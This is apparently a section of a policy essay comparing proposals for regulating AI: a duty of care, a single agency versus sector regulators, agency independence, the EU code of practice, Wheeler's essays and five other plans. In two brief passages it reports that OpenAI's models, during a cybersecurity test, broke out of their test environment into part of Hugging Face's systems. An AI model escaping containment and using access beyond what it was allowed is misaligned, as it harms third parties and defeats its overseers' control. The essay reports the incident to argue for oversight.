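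The agency also cannot simply adopt whatever most developers do. In an earlier case, from 1932, Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most owners did not supply them. He reasoned that an industry may be slow to adopt sensible precautions. Codes drafted with developers carry the same risk, since developers have an interest in calling their current practice reasonable. The agency's power to amend a code line by line matters more here than for a technical standard on connecting two messaging services.

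The duty's older cases also help assign responsibility along the supply chain. Buick was liable for a defective wheel another company had made. By analogy, a company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model could not blame every failure on the model's developer. But the analogy leaves open what the developer owes for uses it did not choose, since a general-purpose model has thousands of foreseeable uses and a wheel has only one.

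The analogy is weakest on timing. A platform can usually change a harmful feature overnight, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies. Harm can also occur before there is any product. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts that in July, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test of its own models, they broke out of the test environment and into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A duty that began at release would not have covered that test. The 2020 paper asks companies to look for risks while designing a product, before release, but for AI the duty would have to extend to training, testing and internal use.

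### One agency or the sectoral patchwork

As of late 2026, no federal agency has general responsibility for AI. Agencies apply existing laws, and states have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and imposes fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits from 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

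These laws address model releases but don't protect a developer whose cloud provider mistreats it. That developer would have to rely on antitrust law, but the law firm Axinn noted that the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave antitrust enforcers no role in policing competition in AI. Panelists at a conference Axinn covered expected state attorneys general to step in.

The federal government has tried to override the state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and it is doubtful that the FCC can displace one. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC, having renounced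 its authority over broadband, could not bar states from passing their own net neutrality laws, and the agency has an even weaker claim to authority over AI models.

There is a reasonable case for some federal override. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, wants Congress to displace conflicting state laws on how companies design, develop and train models, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state. So far the conflicts are modest. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. The case for override will grow stronger if more states regulate the models themselves, but it supports replacing state laws with a federal standard, not simply removing them.

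In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) make the most recent case for a single agency. They borrow the idea of "technical debt", the extra work that builds up when programmers build on hasty code. Governments run up "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing new ones. Developers train AI on data from the web, social media and data brokers, using cloud infrastructure, and people reach it through search engines, browsers and app stores. Congress never wrote rules for those markets. Ramzanali and Lenhart think a law covering a few frontier developers "may be necessary today" but would not address those markets. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data.

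Their main example of a patch is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Kimmelman's lesson from the Carterfone is that an agency cannot go on ruling on one device at a time. In June the government was still handling AI models case by case, and it had no public procedure for moving beyond that.

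The argument is weakest on politics. Software engineers can stop adding features while they rebuild the code, but Congress does not have that control over the companies or over itself. An agency covering safety, competition and privacy would face opponents of all three, and Congress has passed none of the platform rules that Kimmelman asked for in 2019. A narrower law on model releases might have a better chance of passing. The cloud case still supports Ramzanali and Lenhart on the substance, since even a perfect release law would not address it.

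The best argument for sector regulators is that they know how people use AI in their fields. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) understands how doctors read a scan and how a missed tumour harms a patient. To deal with software that keeps changing, it lets the maker of a medical device describe planned updates in advance and then make them without a new application each time. A general AI agency would need years to learn as much about medicine, and it would also have to learn about lending and aviation. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, Alexander Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues against treating AI as a technology that needs "an entirely new policy vocabulary". A lender that must explain why it refused a loan must do so whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

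This argument works well for uses of AI but poorly for the models themselves. Hospitals, banks and airlines may all use the same few models, and it makes little sense for each sector's regulator to test them separately. Some dangers, such as the escape at OpenAI, also don't belong to any sector. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin examine how law could regulate AI as a technology and not only in particular applications. Public Knowledge, which Kimmelman once led, similarly complains that the law on platforms scatters protection "among a confusing number of agencies".

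The 2020 paper's division of duties is workable: it left medical technology with the FDA and gave the new agency the duties that cut across industries. For AI, the new agency could test general-purpose models, police the cloud market, and pass its findings to the regulators who oversee particular uses. The new agency and those regulators would argue about the boundary between their duties, as the FCC did for years over where telephone service ended and data processing began.

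### Independence from the president

Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman designed their commission on the older model, with staggered terms and no more than two of three members from one party. Staggered terms mean little if the president can dismiss a commissioner at any time. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the FTC from removal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without citing any of these grounds. That September, the Court let her removal stand while it considered, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

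If presidents can remove commissioners at will, an AI agency would be only as independent as each president allowed. The FCC's statute, for example, has never expressly protected commissioners from removal, and in December 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, told senators that the agency was not formally independent. An AI regulator in that position could be lenient with a company the president favoured or delay the models of one he disliked. Limiting how many members can come from one party would not help much, since a president can leave the other party's seats empty.

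Other parts of the design do not depend on the commissioners' job security. The commissioners would have to take public comments and give reasons for their decisions, which courts could review. Injured companies could sue under a code without waiting for the agency. These provisions would have made the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI much harder to impose and lift in private. Doubts about independence are also a reason to leave states some power to enforce the rules, even if Congress sets a single national standard, so that states can still act if a president neglects the law.

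### Europe's code of practice

Kimmelman wanted companies to help write codes under the threat of stricter regulation. The European Union has tried this with AI developers. Its AI Act of 2024 placed duties on developers of general-purpose models and called for a code of practice explaining how to comply. If the code failed, the European Commission could write common rules itself, much as the Digital Platform Agency could act without its Code Council.

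Independent experts, many of them academics, chaired the working groups and wrote the European code, whereas industry would hold half the seats on the 2020 paper's Code Council. Developers, campaigners and others commented on successive drafts. The work took a little over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025, compared with the six months the 2020 paper allows the Code Council. It finished two months past the deadline but in time for the duties to take effect that August. The finished code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

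OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both are still bound by the Act and must show compliance in some other way for the parts they did not sign. Under Kimmelman's design, an adopted code would bind every company it covered, so neither could have opted out. But binding codes also give companies more reason to fight over the drafting and then to sue. Europe may have finished so quickly partly because a company that disliked the result could decline to sign.

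Using independent drafters did not end the worry about capture. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the largest developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did. The code's effects are hard to separate from those of the law behind it. OpenAI reported the July escape to the Commission's AI Office as well as to the public, and LawAI contrasts this with doubts about whether American state laws could handle such an event. But LawAI also treats the European duty to report as less certain than the disclosure might suggest.

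## Wheeler's AI proposals and other American plans compared

Wheeler has applied the 2020 paper's ideas to AI in several essays for Brookings, written without Verveer or Kimmelman. Other Americans have proposed quite different plans, some of which start from the same telephone history.

### Wheeler in 2023: codes for a fast-moving technology

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Wheeler responded a month later with *The three challenges of AI regulation*. He begins with speed and argues, as the 2020 paper did, that detailed industrial-era rules cannot keep up, this time with AI. He also opposes letting the companies write their own rules, because he blames that policy for the platforms' record on privacy and misinformation.

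Wheeler's list of what to regulate starts with conduct that is already illegal. A scammer can now clone a relative's voice from three seconds of audio, but existing agencies can prosecute that as fraud. AI will also worsen harms that platforms already cause, such as the loss of privacy, and he wants those harms dealt with at their source. For new dangers from AI itself, he relies on the duty of care, backed by transparency. Companies would, for example, give outside researchers access to models and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. AI that could endanger critical infrastructure would face stricter rules than AI in a video game.

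Wheeler wants a new agency to do this, but he doubts it should issue licences. A licence protects the companies that already hold one, because a newcomer must persuade a government office where large firms have more influence. Six weeks later, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that partly avoids this problem. As Mark MacCarthy explains in *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023), only dominant platforms would need a licence, so a small rival could start without one.

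Wheeler proposes codes of conduct instead of licences. The agency picks a problem, sets a deadline, and publishes a report on the harm and possible remedies. Experts from industry, civil society and government then draft a code, which the agency can edit line by line before approving and enforcing it. An advisory group watches the results and points out new problems, which start the process again.

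Much of this comes from the 2020 paper, including the duty of care, the specialist agency and the enforceable codes. The transparency rules are new, and the agency has a larger role at the start, making its case before the drafters begin, whereas the 2020 plan left the Code Council to gather the evidence. Wheeler had already enlarged the agency's role in *A focused federal agency is necessary to oversee Big Tech*, a brief he wrote alone soon after the joint paper, in which the agency chooses the industry and public members of each drafting group. This settles who chooses the drafters, which the joint paper left open, but a captured agency could choose people who suit the industry.

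Wheeler uses the technical standard for mobile phones, which the industry has revised from the first generation to the fifth, as his model for fast rule-making. It is a poor example of speed because a new generation has arrived only about once a decade.

### Wheeler in 2026: open access first

Wheeler returned to AI in February 2026, on the thirtieth anniversary of the Telecommunications Act, with *Governing the AI transition* (2026). He credits Congress with aiming the Act at market power without trying to predict technology, but he admits that the largest companies won anyway and that much of the old AT&T has recombined.

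In the telephone era the chokepoint was the wire into the home. Wheeler sees several chokepoints in AI, which he divides into layers of chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company that controls one layer can use it to shut rivals out of the next. He expects competition to make models cheaper and more alike, so developers will look for profit in applications they build into office software and phones, which customers find hard to leave.

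He proposes two steps, both under an independent expert agency. Companies would first have to offer computing power and models on fair and non-discriminatory terms, let customers move their data, and stop using defaults and bundles to exclude rivals. The second step would be safety evaluations, audits, consumer protection and antitrust enforcement.

A month later, in *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026), he disputed the argument that AI should be lightly regulated because the early internet was. He argued that public policy had kept the internet open. Researchers built its first long-distance links on a telephone network that had to carry their traffic, and a 1956 settlement had already opened AT&T's patents to others.

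The duty to deal plays little part in Wheeler's 2023 essay. Both 2026 essays center on it, although he no longer uses the name, but they no longer include the codes of conduct or the duty of care. He has therefore never applied the full 2020 design to AI.

The order of Wheeler's two steps is hard to defend. He writes that "Step two is impossible without step one", because nobody can audit a system they cannot see, but giving auditors access is different from giving rivals a right to buy a service. California already makes developers publish safety frameworks without making them sell to competitors. Wheeler also exempts national security and safety from the access rules, so someone would have to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding who may use it. If models are becoming alike, few developers will have the power to exclude anyone. His case for compulsory access is stronger for cloud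 computing and for the default settings on phones.

Kimmelman signed none of these essays. In his own papers he puts connection with rivals and a ban on discrimination first, which is closer to Wheeler's 2026 position than to his 2023 one. Their clearest difference is an older one, over whether an existing agency could do the job. Kimmelman would have accepted one if it were strengthened, while Wheeler, in his solo brief, rejects adapting an agency that Congress designed for another era. Kimmelman also wanted companies to know in advance whether the rules applied to them, and Wheeler's 2026 essays contain no test for that.

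### Five other plans

**Hundt's commission.** Reed Hundt chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997 and oversaw its first rules under the 1996 Act. In a chapter of *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), a volume from the American Enterprise Institute, he proposes a bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Commission modelled on the FCC of those years. He gives nine reasons, ranging from engineered viruses and lost jobs to electricity for data centres and competition with China. Only Congress could settle some of these, such as the federal deficit, so his commission would be partly a planning body. He is more patient than Wheeler about market power. He thinks the lesson of the 1990s is that the government should not intervene too early against "what may appear to be bottlenecks". He regrets Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and wonders whether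 companies will claim the same immunity when AI agents post.

Mark Jamison, who edited the volume, replies that such a commission would inevitably freeze a fast-changing industry in place. He credits the 1996 Act with removing legal barriers but thinks its attempts to manage competition failed, especially the leasing rules. He treats mobile phones as the best example of a market left alone. But Ruth Milkman, who advised Hundt at the FCC, told the conference that led to the volume that wireless competition had depended on rules for interconnection, number portability and how much spectrum one company could own. The economist John Mayo cautions that so much changed at once after 1996 that economists cannot isolate the Act's effects, which is a problem for both sides. He finds "more reflection than research" on the subject.

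**Utility law for each layer.** In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman go further than Wheeler on market power. They cite 2023 estimates that Nvidia had 80 to 95% of the market for AI processors, and would require chip companies to treat customers equally while supplies are short. Their boldest proposal would separate cloud computing from the businesses that build models and applications. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. Kimmelman would try a ban on discrimination first and order functional separation if it failed. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation because it is easier to police. A regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business, while a ban on discrimination needs audits, or complaints from customers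 who may fear their supplier. One drawback of separation is that Google, for instance, could no longer design its models and cloud together. Narechania and Sitaraman would also consider price regulation, publicly owned cloud computing and cooperatives. They leave open whether Congress, regulators or courts should impose these duties.

The Digital Platform Commission Act, which Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced in May 2023, came closest to putting the 2020 design into law. It would have created a five-member commission with the power to make rules and impose fines. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), the senators had revised an earlier version to cover algorithm-generated content and to require audits and public risk assessments from certain platforms. A summary from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2024)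 describes an 18-member Code Council, with six members from platforms, six from public interest groups and universities, and six technical experts. The commission could adopt or ignore the council's advice. LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists only one action on the bill, its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

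**Licensed private regulators.** The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the required results, and each AI developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and could lose their licences if they failed to deliver those results. The danger is that a regulator will go easy on the developers that pay it. Banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. The government can catch a lax regulator if it can measure results, such as crashes per mile for self-driving cars. This is harder with rare disasters, because the government can't tell from a regulator's record whether it is careless until a disaster happens.

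The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would leave AI mainly to existing law and opposes a new regulator. In Jamison's volume, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute draws on telecom to argue for a similar approach. He says the 1996 Act did the most good by leaving online services alone while the FCC focused on telephones and cable. Three of the FCC's orders on local competition ran to 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes. But Jamison, who largely agrees with Thierer, concedes that the FCC unintentionally helped the web by keeping transmission open and data services unregulated. The closest equivalent for AI would be light rules for applications combined with open access to computing power. That is nearer to Wheeler's first step than to Cato's position.

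| Plan | Who regulates | Firms covered | Who writes the rules | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Agency (2020) | New federal agency with three commissioners | Systemically important platforms for the duty to deal; wider but less clear for the duty of care | Code Council, half industry and half public, recommends; agency decides | Fines, injunctions and claims by injured parties |
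| Wheeler on AI (2023 and 2026) | New expert agency | AI companies according to risk; access duties for those that control chokepoints | Mixed group of experts drafts; agency edits and approves (2023) | Agency enforces the code; no scale of penalties |
| Hundt | New bipartisan commission | AI in general, with no threshold | Commission, after public comment | No penalties specified |
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Left open | Powerful firms at each layer, especially chips, cloud and models | Congress, regulators or courts | Depends on the law used |
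| Bennet and Welch bill | New federal commission with five members | Digital platforms, with extra duties for systemically important ones | Code Council, one-third platforms, recommends; commission decides | Fines |
| Hadfield and Clark | Private regulators under government licence | Developers that the government requires to hire a regulator | Government sets results; private regulators choose methods | Regulator acts against the developer; government can revoke the regulator's licence |
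| Cato Institute | Existing agencies and courts | Any firm subject to general law | Legislatures, through general law | Existing penalties and lawsuits |

### Market power or safety first

Narechania and Sitaraman give the best reason for starting with market power, which is that a company without rivals has little need to fix its product. They imagine a maker of cancer-detection software whose exclusive data gives it control of the market, so it can charge more and spend less on accuracy.

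Competition helps most when customers can see the harm and switch to another company. It does much less to protect outsiders, such as patients at a hospital that a criminal shuts down with the help of an AI model, and it could even increase the danger. In his 2023 essay, Wheeler warned that the race between AI companies could become reckless without rules, yet his remedy in 2026 is more competition. Letting more companies build applications on existing models wouldn't necessarily speed up that race, but guaranteeing computing power to every new laboratory might.

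Bottlenecks can also be useful for safety. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that making cloud companies liable for what their customers do would push them to screen those customers, though they accept that screening could keep newcomers out. Three large cloud companies would be easier to supervise than thirty small ones. For the most capable models, then, lawmakers would need to write the access rules and the safety rules together. Wheeler does not attempt this in either of his 2026 essays.

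### Industry's part in the rules

Developers know their systems better than any regulator, so most of these plans need their help, but that doesn't settle how much power developers should have. Industry would hold half the seats on the 2020 Code Council, enough to block a code. If the Bennet and Welch council decided by majority vote, platforms would need three allies to block one. That seems a clear improvement, provided the technical experts do not depend on the platforms for work. Hadfield and Clark give private companies much more responsibility, and the government would need considerable expertise of its own to check them.

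Narechania and Sitaraman can rely less on industry because their main rules are simpler. A regulator can tell whether a cloud company also sells AI models without a developer's help, but it would need that help to decide which tests a dangerous model must pass. Codes drafted with industry therefore make more sense for safety than for market structure.

### Whether a new agency is worth its cost

MacCarthy argues that even a well-written law needs an agency. European law gave people the right to move their data from one company to another, but regulators still had to decide whether that data included conclusions the first company had drawn about them. They also had to protect other people whose messages and contact details were in the files. Limiting how the new company could use those details would protect privacy, while letting it use them to win customers would help competition. MacCarthy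 wants one agency to judge both the privacy and the competition questions.

The long fight over two definitions in the net neutrality cases supports Jamison's warning about frozen categories. But regulation can continue without an agency. By Jamison's own account, the regional Bell companies filed thousands of requests to escape the restrictions in the 1982 settlement, and the court that handled them became a slow regulator itself.

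MacCarthy would prefer a new agency, but he recognises that this is expensive and that Congress may refuse. His alternative is to pass the new rules now, give them to the FTC, and move them to a specialist agency later. The history cited in Wheeler's solo brief fits this route better than it fits Wheeler's own proposal. Congress gave responsibility for radio to the Department of Commerce and Labor in 1912 and created a specialist commission only in 1927. The FTC likewise oversaw the securities market until the SEC took over in 1934. Kimmelman's willingness to build on an existing agency is compatible with MacCarthy's plan. The FTC would be a reasonable home for rules on access to cloud computing, since it already enforces competition law, but it would have to hire most of the people it needed to test AI models.
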